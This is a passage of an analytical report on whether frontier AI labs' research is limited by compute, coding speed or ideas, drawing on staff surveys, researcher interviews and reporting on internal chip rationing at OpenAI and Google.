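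These questions concern what drove progress across the whole field, and an input can drive progress without being scarce for individual researchers. In CSET's survey, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that more compute had produced the past decade's progress, the highest figure for any factor, yet only about a fifth would buy compute first if their budget doubled. Respondents also expected compute to matter less over the next decade, with 40% strongly agreeing that it would drive progress and 53% saying the same of better algorithms.

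### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) differs from the other surveys because everyone in it worked at a frontier lab. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from February and August of that year of employees using Claude Code, its coding agent. Of the 132, 68 responded to posts on internal message channels and 64 answered direct messages sent to 207 people across 20 teams. The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to answer.

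None of the 24 questions in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* concerns compute, the experiment queue or what limits the pace of research. Respondents gave their team and whether their role was mostly research or mostly engineering, then estimated how much they used Claude and how much more they got done. On average, they used it in 59% of their work and reported a 50% gain in productivity, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. The highest possible answer was a gain of more than 100%, so respondents whose output had tripled would have given the same answer as those whose output had grown tenfold.

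One employee called the "cold start problem" probably the biggest blocker to working with Claude at the time. Employees know a great deal about their team's code that Claude doesn't, and explaining it can take longer than doing the job. Some spent more time on certain tasks with Claude than without it, because they had to debug and tidy its code and understand code they hadn't written. More than half could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. Staff preferred to delegate tasks whose results were easy to check, and generally kept high-level design and decisions that needed taste for themselves.

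All of these are limits on human time and judgement. But the interviewers were asking about Claude, so a researcher whose main problem was a four-day wait for chips had little reason to mention it. The absence of compute from their answers therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had enough.

The usage data are more informative. On the pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, 54.6% of Claude Code use went on building new features, and much of that was running extra experiments. So the team had ideas for experiments it had lacked the time or skills to run, and at least some chips to run them on. If no chips had been available, faster coding would mostly have lengthened the queue for them. However, Anthropic doesn't say how large the extra experiments were or whether they displaced others. The Forethought interviewees would have expected this gain for small experiments, which are limited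 mainly by coding time. The gain shows little about runs that need thousands of chips.

Staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise. That work included experiments but also dashboards, documentation and small repairs, so much of it may have done little to speed up research.

### A question that would separate the answers

None of these surveys asked frontier lab staff to choose between more chips and faster coding, and a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025) didn't either. Its 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks. In 2026, METR and Anthropic both collected staff estimates of uplift, but uplift depends on how much AI helps a researcher, so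 it doesn't show which resources they lack.

Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion of asking managers about twice the researchers, twice the compute and both is a good starting point, though it concerns headcount rather than speed. A version for individual researchers could read:

> Think about your team's research over the next three months, with the AI tools you have today. How much more progress, in per cent, would the team make if nothing changed except that:
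>
> 1. its allocation of experiment compute doubled, with no other team losing chips;
> 2. everyone on the team could write and debug code twice as fast;
> 3. both of these happened;
> 4. the team had twice as many untested ideas, as good as the ones it has now?

A team is compute-bound if its first answer is larger than its second, and engineering-bound if the second is larger. If the first two answers are close to zero and the fourth is large, the team is idea-bound.

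The third answer shows whether a researcher thinks chips and coding speed are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. With Greenblatt's weights, the first three answers would be at most about 37%, 46% and 100%, and the two separate gains would compound to give the combined one. If a researcher instead answered 33%, 33% and 100%, the separate gains would compound to only about 77%, which would mean the researcher sees the two as complements. A lab where many people answered that way would gain relatively little from faster coding unless it also got more chips.

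Respondents would need to answer separately for small experiments and for runs close in size to the lab's biggest models. Otherwise a researcher who tests ideas on eight chips and one who needs eight thousand could give opposite answers, and averaging them would misrepresent both.

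## What named researchers have said in public

Interviewers have asked some frontier researchers, on the record, questions close to the one missing from the surveys. Many of the fullest answers come from the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose host, Dwarkesh Patel, talks to AI researchers for hours and presses them for reasons. Only a few researchers have answered, and they work for companies that compete for money and staff. But they explain their answers, so outsiders can check their reasoning.

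### Compute and taste at Google, March 2024

In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, Patel asked both guests what would happen if a thousand AI copies of each of them worked on AI research. Douglas was then at Google DeepMind, mostly making its Gemini models faster and cheaper to run. He answered that compute would hold the copies back because "most of the labs are somewhat compute bound" and there are always more experiments to run. Biologists face a similar limit because they have to grow cells before they can learn from them.

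When Patel asked what an AI agent would have to do to speed up research, Douglas said the Gemini team was held back less by engineering than by "compute to run and get signal, and taste". Douglas argued that if engineering were the main limit, Google could speed Gemini up by moving over hundreds or thousands of its roughly 180,000 employees, many of whom are excellent programmers. Bricken, who studied the inner workings of models at Anthropic, replied that this was true of Gemini but that Bricken's own team badly wanted engineers.

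The staffing argument is good evidence that more engineers would add little, but much weaker evidence that faster engineers would add little. Douglas had just explained that a codebase shared by many people becomes complex and slows everyone down. Alec Radford, who did much of OpenAI's pioneering work, reportedly worked mostly in a simple notebook while someone else turned the results into production code. Douglas also said that the best researchers stand out for how quickly they try small experiments. So even if Gemini's researchers were short of chips and research taste, faster coding could still have helped them a good deal.

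Patel then asked how much more effective Douglas would be with ten times as many chips for experiments. Douglas said the whole Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, apparently by dividing five by ten. In a formula like Greenblatt's, Douglas's estimate implies an exponent on compute of log 5 ÷ log 10, or about 0.70. Greenblatt's preferred weight of 0.45 would give a speedup of 2.8 times for the same increase in compute.

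If the two exponents add up to one, Douglas's guess leaves 0.30 for labour. This falls within the range of 0.10 to 0.44 implied by the answers of Forethought's anonymous interviewees, who were asked the opposite question in the same month. The agreement is some evidence for the estimate, though Douglas was guessing on the spot. His compute exponent of 0.70 may be too high for experiment compute alone, because a programme with ten times the chips would train bigger models as well as run more tests.

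### When small experiments mislead

Labs predict how a large model will perform by training a series of smaller ones, plotting the results and extending the curve. Douglas said researchers never know whether the trend will hold. Some changes that help a small model hurt a large one, so researchers have to guess from the curve and from intuition. This is also why labs keep doing huge training runs when they could give those chips to researchers. A lab that improved its methods only at small scale might end up with methods that never work at full size.

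Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who helped to lead Gemini, were less worried about chips in February 2025. Dean was Google's chief scientist, and Shazeer had co-invented the transformer. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Patel asked what their work would be like with an enormous AI workforce. Shazeer said that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has about a 2% chance of working, so a lab should try hundreds or thousands. "We have plenty of compute," he said, and estimated that a top lab has about a million times as much as it took to train the first transformer. Everyone wants to run their experiment at maximum scale, which he called "a human problem". Dean suggested testing 100,000 ideas on a problem one thousandth of the full size and scaling up the promising ones.

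However, Dean's search can take a lot of compute. A thousand tests at a thousandth of full size use as much compute as one full-size run, and a hundred thousand use as much as a hundred. So "plenty" is believable for the number of ideas that people can come up with and code by hand, but much less so for the number that a large AI workforce could produce.

When small experiments mislead, a lab can seem to be short of chips or judgement. Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, of which two would improve its final model, in line with Shazeer's 2%. It tests them all at a thousandth of full size, which takes a tenth of the compute of a full-size run. Twelve look promising, including the two good ones. Testing those twelve again at a tenth of full size would take the compute of 1.2 full-size runs, but the lab can spare only enough for 0.6, so it tests six. If it picks them at random, it finds one good idea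 on average.

With twice the chips, the lab would test all twelve ideas and find both good ones. It would also find both if someone on the team understood the small-scale results well enough to rule out six of the ten bad ideas. When small-scale results are a poor guide to large-scale ones, testing ideas takes a lot of compute, so a lab can either get more compute or use better judgment to test fewer ideas. Douglas's pairing of compute with taste fits this middle stage well.

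Shazeer said the largest-scale experiments are the one thing that doesn't speed up, because a lab runs each of them only once and then puts brilliant people in a room to work out why the model does or doesn't perform well. Dean answered that "more hardware is a good solution." Both can be right, since more hardware would shorten the run or allow a second one for comparison. But a lab that got more chips would be tempted to train a bigger model, and would again have only one run to interpret.

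### Reasoning models needed an idea first and chips later

By May 2025, when Patel interviewed Douglas and Bricken again, Douglas had moved to Anthropic and was working on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, such as code that passes its tests. This method had produced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Patel paraphrased Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that only about $1 million went into reinforcement learning and that compute did not yet limit it. Patel asked why labs spent so little on it when they were spending hundreds of millions on their base models.

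Douglas compared scaling up compute to launching a space mission. A crew that waits for better engines can overtake one that left earlier, and likewise a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it spends heavily. He didn't expect the wait to last. OpenAI had already put ten times as much compute into its o3 model as into its predecessor, o1, and everyone else was scaling up too. He thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to o1 because it could still match the compute used to train o1, and he expected the gap to widen over the year.

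In *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, a 2026 interview, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen described how the company took up reasoning. It already had a promising way to improve its models, and people there asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" OpenAI pursued reasoning because a few researchers, including Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, were convinced of it, and Chen said getting everyone behind it still took a lot of steering.

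Together, these accounts describe a method that first needed someone to believe in it, then some months of work on the algorithm, and only then a great many chips. Over about two years, a researcher working on reinforcement learning could have truthfully named each of these as the main limit. But this is only one case, and people retell it because it worked. Nobody outside the labs knows how many equally convinced researchers were wrong.

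In the same 2025 conversation, Douglas recalled Shazeer's own figure, by then 5%, for the share of ideas that work. Douglas argued that even an AI without Shazeer's intuition would matter enormously if it could implement the ideas and make Shazeer 100 times as fast. Patel pointed out that Shazeer wouldn't have the compute to try them all, and neither guest addressed this. The objection is serious because, at the same hit rate, a hundred times as many ideas would need a hundred times as many tests, which would take far more compute unless most of the tests could be very small.

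Bricken expected that once a researcher can launch 100 agents at a time, the bottleneck would become "can I as the human verify the answer?" Bricken suggested scoring results automatically and giving more weight to a finding that 20 of the 100 agents reach. But agreement among 20 copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 people, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

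### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever made the best-known case that ideas are scarcer than chips. He was chief scientist at OpenAI before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which was doing research and selling nothing when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. Patel asked whether a new era of research would still need tremendous amounts of compute.

Sutskever said that from 2012 to 2020 researchers tinkered and looked for interesting results, and that from about 2020 to 2025 they scaled up a known method, training on more data with more compute. Companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, he said, but everyone ended up doing the same thing, and the field now has "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

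Sutskever said that in the 1990s people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. Now, he said, compute is large enough that researchers may not need much more of it to prove an idea. He gave the example of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, which used two graphics chips. The experiments behind the transformer in 2017 used at most 64 chips, which he equated to about two of today's.

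These figures leave out the compute used to find the winning experiment. If one idea in 50 works, as Shazeer suggested, and each needs two modern chips for a test, the search takes the equivalent of 100 chips for the length of one test, which is still tiny. But Shazeer was talking about good ideas in general, and an idea as important as the transformer must be far rarer. At one in 10,000, the search would need 20,000 chips, which only a rich lab could spare. Researchers with better taste need fewer tests, so Sutskever's conclusion depends on researchers being good at choosing which ideas to test.

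Patel also objected that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that people built on it because it kept working at larger and larger scales. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer without the compute that other labs have. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion and had more compute for research than people assumed. He said its rivals' much larger sums go largely to serving customers, and much of their staff's work goes into product features. Patel then cited public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever answered that OpenAI spreads its compute over many more lines of work.

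A rough calculation makes that reply more plausible. Chen said in 2026 that OpenAI's research has three main areas (pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment with post-training) and that each organisation ties three to five bets into the main plan. If OpenAI split $5–6 billion evenly among those 9 to 15 bets, each would get between about $330 million and $670 million a year, and SSI's $3 billion could match one of them for at least four years if SSI spent it all on chips. But OpenAI surely doesn't split its compute evenly, and its largest bets must get several times the average. SSI could probably afford to prove one unusual idea, but it could not afford to compete with OpenAI on the ideas that OpenAI takes most seriously.

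Sutskever accepted that a company wanting to build the very best system benefits from much more compute, especially when all its rivals use the same approach. "Enough compute" therefore meant enough to convince people that an idea is right. His own company depends on this being true. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models, but "something important" would still be missing. In the interview he had said the most fundamental gap was that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. If he is right, using more chips on the current approach would make progress look healthy without solving the main problem.

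### Engineering after the code is written

Researchers who stress engineering in public mostly mean making a huge training run work and finding out why it doesn't, and seldom mean writing code. Shazeer told Patel in 2025 that many things can make a large model slightly worse, such as a flaw in the data or numbers stored with too little precision, and that nobody may notice. Dean said this is because neural networks tolerate errors, often learning to work around a mistake instead of failing. Some bugs make the model better, and researchers discover something new that way.

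Combining improvements takes engineering as well. Researchers develop most of their ideas separately, and a change to how the model handles video may interfere with a change to how it updates its parameters. Shazeer told Patel that good ideas fail to work together 50% of the time. Someone then has to debug the combination. More runs would help locate the fault, but a person still has to choose which ones, so this work takes chips, engineering time and judgement.

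The pace can be much faster at small scale. Shazeer described a dream of waking up with an idea, coding it and seeing the first results the same day, which he thought very achievable with a simple codebase for experiments. Dean added that each experiment should take an hour or two instead of two weeks. Coding agents help most with this kind of work.

Better engineering can also substitute for more chips. The investor Anjney Midha told Latent Space that the best labs now get 60–70% of their chips' theoretical maximum performance in a training run. Google's PaLM model reached about 46% in 2022, and some earlier models reached about 30%. Going from 30% to 60% has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The best labs have less left to gain, since even perfect engineering would give a lab already at 65% at most about half as much again. Chen was more optimistic about engineering, saying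 that every time people predicted a bottleneck would stop AI models from scaling further, either better engineering or a new research insight got past it.

### What researchers said in 2026, once agents wrote the code

In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that coding changed in December 2025, when new models raised the share of a person's tasks that AI could do from about 20% to about 80% (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). One engineer Brockman works with had been unable to get AI to do low-level systems work, but now gives it a design document and gets back a working, measured and tuned program. In April, Chiang noted from an interview with Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company's coding agent, Codex, was already doing most of its coding.

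Brockman's comments suggest that slow coding was not the main limit. When Kantrowitz asked why OpenAI was shutting down its video generator, Brockman said the field's problem was "too much opportunity". He said almost any mathematically sound idea now gives decent results, given enough engineering and compute. OpenAI would not have enough compute even for its two top priorities, he said, which were a personal assistant and an AI that carries out hard tasks. He added that the pain of deciding who gets compute "goes up, not down, over time".

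Most of that shortage comes from customers. Brockman said compute was limited because there was so much demand for every model, and the priorities he listed were products. Kantrowitz interviewed him again in July about OpenAI's plan to merge chat and agents. In that interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman argued that there would never be enough compute to satisfy demand and that compute would decide the AI race. This is consistent with Shazeer's "plenty" and Sutskever's "sufficient", which were about testing ideas, but researchers have to share the lab's chips with customers.

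When Brockman spoke of "too much opportunity" and Sutskever of a shortage of ideas, they were talking about different things. Brockman meant the many directions in which existing methods can go, including video, speech, robotics and science, while Sutskever meant new methods. Douglas had also said in 2024 that many researchers keep long lists of ideas and that the hard part is choosing among them.

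In February 2026, Amodei gave a different reason for a shortage of chips. Anthropic could have ordered more, but he warned that a company whose growth forecasts are off by just a year could go bankrupt (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). A researcher at Anthropic may therefore be short of chips because the company has decided not to risk buying more. Better research tools would change that only by making the company more confident about its future revenue.

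In an interview that month, according to a summary by Stellar Moments, Amodei also estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's work overall by roughly 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, although some engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. In August 2025, six months before the interview, Anthropic's staff said in a company survey that Claude made them 50% more productive on average. In Greenblatt's formula, a 50% gain in labour productivity would raise the pace by about 25%, five times what Amodei reported for the same period. By the same formula, a total speedup of 15–20% would mean that labour had become only 1.3 to 1.4 times as productive.

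The small total fits Douglas's view from 2024 that engineering was not the main limit at a big lab. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that staff overestimated their gains. Amodei's figure isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and "total speedup" may cover the whole company, not only research. The figure had also roughly tripled or quadrupled in six months.

Several of these speakers say that people still have to decide what to do. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in February that Anthropic still hires engineers because someone has to prompt the AI, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and "decide what to build next" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Brockman compared the automated researcher that OpenAI was building to a junior colleague who goes down useless paths if left alone for too long. He said a person with a vision could direct it without having the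 mechanical skills.

Asked in June how someone without a doctorate could develop research taste, Chen called it "a little bit overrated" and recommended reproducing published results exactly, down to the training curves. But later in the same interview Chen said that what separates researchers is "how often they're pointed in the right direction", which is roughly what others mean by taste. The two remarks are compatible if taste matters a lot but people can learn it by practising. Taste would then be a less permanent limit than a fixed supply of chips.

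The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos said in February that getting a first answer to a question used to mean putting something together clumsily or asking a student to run a quick test. Now it takes "just me, Claude Code, and a few days of GPU time" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent has removed the human effort from that first step, and most of what is left is waiting for chips, as in the ten-week project.

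So agents have changed what researchers say limits them, but less than the change in coding might suggest. Douglas, then at Google, already ranked engineering below compute and taste in 2024. In 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic named the same two limits, with more emphasis on chips because their companies' products now use so many. All the lab staff quoted from 2026 work at those two companies, which sell some of the most popular AI products. Researchers at a lab with fewer customers, such as SSI, could reasonably give a different answer.

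Ideas may be the next limit to change. In April, Pachocki called continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training has finished, "the key" and said OpenAI was already building it, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. In June, Chen doubted that people had many new bets left to make, because models would soon come up with more of the innovations themselves. Chiang says OpenAI aims to build a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

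According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Anthropic foresaw in February 2026 a phase in which AI advances quickly at anything done on a computer, while progress in biology and materials science depends on robots or people with the dexterity to do the lab work. AI research doesn't need that kind of lab, but its experiments still have to run on chips. If models take over choosing experiments as well as coding them, only compute would remain of the two limits Douglas named in 2024.

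## How researchers describe the rationing of compute inside labs

Brockman was one of the people deciding who gets compute when he described how painful those decisions are. Researchers who have to ask for chips have also described the process, usually after leaving their labs. Their accounts cover how labs normally divide their chips and two disputes, one at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 and one at Google in 2026.

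### From a long-range plan to a running job

Labs assign most of their chips long before researchers think of experiments to run on them. Google plans its supply two to three years ahead, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the current supply reflects choices he made in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Some of that supply is already sold to cloud customers, and on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April, Pichai called anything Google commits to them "sacrosanct".

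Managers then divide the research share among teams and revise the division as they go. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. By December 2025 its research chiefs, Chen and Pachocki, were reviewing projects every one to two months. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen described how the two of them go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects and rank them. Research staff, then about 500 people, learn the priorities partly from who gets compute. Chen said that exploratory research gets more of it than the training of finished models, and that the hardest part is telling people that the lab can't fund their project right now.

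Researchers also ask for more compute between budget rounds. OpenAI used the term "flex" compute for chips beyond a team's budget, for projects that came up after the last meeting. Chen also said people get "very creative" trying to make backroom deals for chips. In Bloomberg's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), Anna Goldie, who left Google DeepMind to found a start-up, described having to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

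A team can also lose chips it already has. The scheduling software on a shared cluster can usually interrupt a less urgent job to run an urgent one, and the interrupted job saves its progress and resumes later. Insiders have said little in public about how labs set these priorities, but they have described much longer interruptions. Andrew Dai, another former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. An anonymous source told CNBC that Google allocates capacity years in advance but that its priorities can shift with little notice, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*.

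A lab loses a lot of money when its chips have no jobs to run. A one-year contract for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis figures in *硅谷AI现状*, an October 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). At that price, leaving a thousand chips idle for a 60-hour weekend wastes $141,000. Elon Musk has told engineers at SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, that "wasting GPUs" is a firing offence, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). That threat should keep the chips busy, but it also gives researchers a reason to submit weak experiments.

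Chen and Pichai described their own decisions on the record, so their accounts are the best evidence for how the rationing routinely works, though both have reason to make it sound orderly. Dai and Goldie described their own experience and gave their names. The details of OpenAI's flex requests come from anonymous sources, who had a grievance.

### The Superalignment team's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, called Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. The company promised the team a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over the next four years. Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

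Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to that share. It received a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

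Leike complained publicly in posts on X in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources agreed with him that the problem grew worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff forced Altman's return. They said that without Sutskever nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. One source disagreed about the timing and said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to OODA Loop, a member of the team also told a reporter that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute, though this person may be one of Kahn's sources.

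Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in a reply on X and said OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, with more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. Kahn does not report any mention of the 20% in their reply.

One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how to calculate the promised share. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months, although the closure made the promise much harder to keep. The word "secured" also ties the promise to the chips OpenAI had in July 2023. If that stock had then doubled every year, a team given its full fifth of the 2023 chips would have had 10% of the company's total after one year and 2.5% after three.

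Kahn's sources all asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested OpenAI shares or both. Under the company's exit agreements at the time, former staff who criticised it could lose their shares. The sources had a reason to stay quiet, which makes six matching accounts more credible, but they were also angry at the company.

The dispute is good evidence that the team wanted chips it couldn't get. The team published one set of experiments in December 2023, in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. That fits the definition of a compute-bound team. The dispute doesn't show how short of chips OpenAI as a whole was, because the executives who refused the team's requests could have met them by taking chips from other work, and Leike thought products had come first.

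### Google's credits and its shared pool

Researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs until 2023, each received credits to spend in an internal market where the price of chips rose and fell with demand. Goldie told Bloomberg that colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. A researcher who wanted a bigger run had to give up something else or persuade a colleague to help.

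In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. Dai said individual researchers still have a pool of compute, but it shrinks when the company is training a large model. Those who want more tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, described a carrot of "compute and promo" for joining the big training run and a stick, "that you won't have any accelerators [AI chips] if you don't".

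Rationing changes which ideas people propose. CSET found something similar among academics, who had settled in subfields that needed little compute. If a researcher at Google drops an unusual project before asking for chips, the project never enters the queue, so the length of the queue understates how many ideas the shortage has stopped. The ideas in the queue may also be worse than they look, since researchers chose them partly to please the people who hand out chips.

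Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute to the most important priorities, balancing the needs of customers and users against long-term research. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that compute was "really acutely constrained" and that he now spends an hour a week on its allocation, with figures for each project's and team's use. In October he said that DeepMind's research and its work on frontier models get priority for the company's chips, even if that means "forgoing short-term revenues", and that Google then plans for its other businesses.

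This seems to contradict CNBC's August report that many of Google's researchers are frustrated by how few chips they get while Google Cloud sells them to rivals such as Anthropic. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* links the shortage to the researchers leaving Google. Both accounts could be right. First call applies when Google draws up its plans, and Google can't take back chips it has already promised to customers when a researcher has a good idea. DeepMind could also have first call but use most of its share for Gemini, leaving little for people like Dai. Pichai didn't say how much revenue Google gave up or how much compute it assigned to research.

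### The reports about Shazeer, Hassabis and Brin

In June 2026 Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, less than two years after Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his start-up's team back. In October 量子位 reported that he was forced to leave because Google had reassigned compute away from his team. It also reported that Demis Hassabis had long complained that his projects had too little compute, and that this partly influenced his decision to step down as DeepMind's chief executive. It said Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move resources to projects he considers important.

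量子位 attributes the Shazeer story to unnamed "foreign media", so readers can't trace it to its original source or see how many people confirmed it. The article includes no reply from Google. The claim about Shazeer's chips is hearsay until someone identifies the original report.

The claim about Brin has better support. In August, Cai (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Brin, who holds no executive title, had used his implicit power as co-founder to push resources toward particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Cai attributes this to one anonymous source. Another source said senior leaders in the cloud division expected the appointment of DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, to ease their tensions with the lab over chips. Google declined to answer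 Reuters' questions about Brin's involvement, the changes at DeepMind and staff concerns.

Reporters disagree about why Hassabis stepped aside. According to The Decoder, Semafor reported that nobody forced him out and that he found management unfulfilling. Cai's sources said he had handed Gemini to his deputies soon after getting it started in 2023. Earlier in 2026, Hassabis said publicly that researchers "need a lot of chips" to test new ideas on a large enough scale, as quoted in The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. He was talking about research in general, not complaining about his own allocation.

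Shazeer himself has not blamed compute for his departure. His announcement, quoted in Moyo's *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (2026), called leaving "a difficult decision" and praised his colleagues. Departing executives rarely criticise their employer, so this proves little. In February 2025 he had told Patel that Google had plenty of compute, but he meant plenty for testing ideas, and his team's share could have fallen over the next sixteen months. He may also have had other motives. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes a week of departures across several labs, including that of the Nobel laureate John Jumper from DeepMind to Anthropic, and links them to a widespread belief that human-level AI is near. A month later, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) pointed to low morale inside the company. The story that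 Shazeer left over chips is plausible, since others at Google have given that reason under their own names, but nobody has yet shown it to be true.

### Leaving for more chips, or for control over them

In the summer of 2025, Dai found that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs of a board game who was winning, and he wanted to build a model that could. He concluded that he would never get enough compute for it inside Google and left to found Elorian, which works on visual reasoning. Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind with Misha Laskin in 2024 because he thought Google put too little compute into the later stages of training. He and Laskin already saw reinforcement learning as the next frontier, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained with it, the same year.

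Google offered Goldie more compute to stay, but she left to co-found Ricursive Intelligence. She said the amount she has now is on par with that offer, so the number of chips can't have decided it. She stressed being able to choose how to use them without asking permission. Dai made a similar point about reliability. A start-up that pays for a year of compute will get it, he said, and "No one's going to take it away from you."

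None of these people gave a figure for chips per researcher, but a rough estimate is possible for OpenAI. Patel cited public estimates that the company spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments, and Chen put the research staff at about 500, which makes $10–12 million per person. An H100 rented at $2.35 an hour costs about $20,600 a year, so that would pay for roughly 490 to 580 H100s running nonstop. This calculation ignores bulk discounts, and the actual division is very uneven because Chen's ranking is meant to give some projects far more compute than others.

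A start-up can easily match that average. Ricursive has raised $335 million. If it spent a third of that on chips in one year, ten researchers would each have about as much compute as the average researcher at OpenAI. Together they would have only 2% of OpenAI's experiment compute, too little for the near-full-size tests that show whether an idea works at scale. Researchers who choose an employer by chips per person may therefore get enough compute for small and medium experiments but not for the largest ones.

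These founders compete with Google for staff, so saying that start-ups offer better access to compute helps them recruit. Still, they left jobs at one of the richest labs in the world to act on that view, which is stronger evidence that they believe it than a complaint about waiting for compute would be.

### What a queue for free chips can show

Teams inside most labs pay nothing for their chips. Suppose ten teams have 100 chips each and would each take 300, because even the three-hundredth would be of some use. The lab has 1,000 chips and requests for 3,000, so it looks desperately short. Under Greenblatt's formula, meeting every request would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast, or 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast with the other weights he considers plausible. That would be a large gain, though well short of the threefold increase in chips, and the number of chips requested doesn't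 show which of those figures is right.

If each team had to choose between 50 more chips for a year and about $1 million toward salaries, which cost the lab roughly the same, some would still take the chips. Others would find that they had asked for chips mostly because they were free. Brain's credits forced researchers to make some tradeoffs, since spending credits on one run left fewer for the next. But researchers couldn't use them for hiring or pay, so the price of chips in credits measured only how badly they wanted chips now rather than later.

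Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that the cloud team would also say it doesn't have the compute it wants. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg that "every TPU has three suitors", referring to Google's own chips. When every part of a company reports a shortage, one team's report is little help in judging where an extra chip would do the most good.

Decisions that require giving something up are better evidence. If Google really turns away revenue to keep chips for DeepMind, Pichai believes they are worth more in research and model training than customers would pay for them. By contrast, according to Udinmwen, SpaceX makes more than half its money renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google, and Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine while warning that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI. On that view, an additional chip is worth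 more to SpaceX's rivals than to its own researchers. Both men could be wrong about the value of research, and both were speaking with investors in mind, but each knew what customers would pay for the chips, which a researcher waiting for compute does not.

A lab that values research chips highly may still gain only a little from the next batch. If Chen and Pachocki rank projects well, the ones without chips are the weakest on the list. In the worked queue example, a team with perfect judgement gained only 5% from running its five rejected experiments. If they rank badly, or if good proposals never reach the spreadsheet, extra chips would be worth much more. Google could estimate how much more by comparing the teams whose projects it paused in 2024 with similar teams that kept their chips, and measuring how far behind the paused teams were a year later. It has not published such a comparison.

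## What Anthropic staff told an outside evaluator in 2026

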